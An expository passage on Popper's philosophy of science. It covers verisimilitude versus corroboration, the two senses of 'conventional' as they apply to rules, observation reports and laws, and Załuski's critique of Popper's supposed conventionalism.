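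Scientists could not use even a perfect definition of verisimilitude to tell which of their theories is closer to the truth. In 1972 Popper explained that a theory's degree of corroboration, which reflects only its tests so far, does not measure its verisimilitude. So Thornton's worry about progress remains. Popper can say what it would mean for accepted theories to be true, but he needs something like the inductive principle Lakatos offered him to connect their success in tests with their closeness to the truth.

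### Laws, reports and rules

"Conventional" can mean that people make something so by agreeing on it, as they do with the definition of a planet. It can also mean only that they have to decide whether to accept something, as a jury does. The conventionalist reading depends on treating the second meaning as if it were the first.

| | What people decide | What their decision does not settle |
|---|---|---|
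| Rules of method | Which rules to follow, given their aims | Whether the rules serve those aims |
| Observation reports | When to stop checking and accept a report | Whether the reported event happened |
| Laws | Which laws to propose, use and reject | Whether the laws are true, and what follows from them |

The rules of method are conventions in the first sense, since a rule is in force in a community only because its members follow it. Observation reports are conventions only in the second sense. Popper thought that laws differed from both, because scientists test them against the reports instead of agreeing on them directly.

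Załuski (2003), in *Konwencjonalizm francuski a „konwencjonalizm” K. R. Poppera*, objects that this contrast between reports and laws is misleading. He argues that because observers use theories to interpret what they see, a report is exactly as conventional as the theories behind it. He is right that reports depend on theories, but this dependence makes them more fallible and does not make their truth a matter of agreement. An astronomer who reads the position of Mercury from a photographic plate relies on the laws of optics. If those laws are wrong, her report may be wrong too, and agreeing to use them will not correct it.

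Załuski still concludes that Popper was not a conventionalist. He defines conventionalism as the view that there are no cognitive grounds for choosing between conflicting theories, and Popper always thought that there were. The dispute therefore depends on how good those grounds are. Testability and success in past tests are different from convenience or taste, but Popper never showed that they lead to the truth. Scientists therefore accept a law through a series of decisions that they can defend but not prove correct, while the law's truth depends on the planets, ravens or other things it describes.
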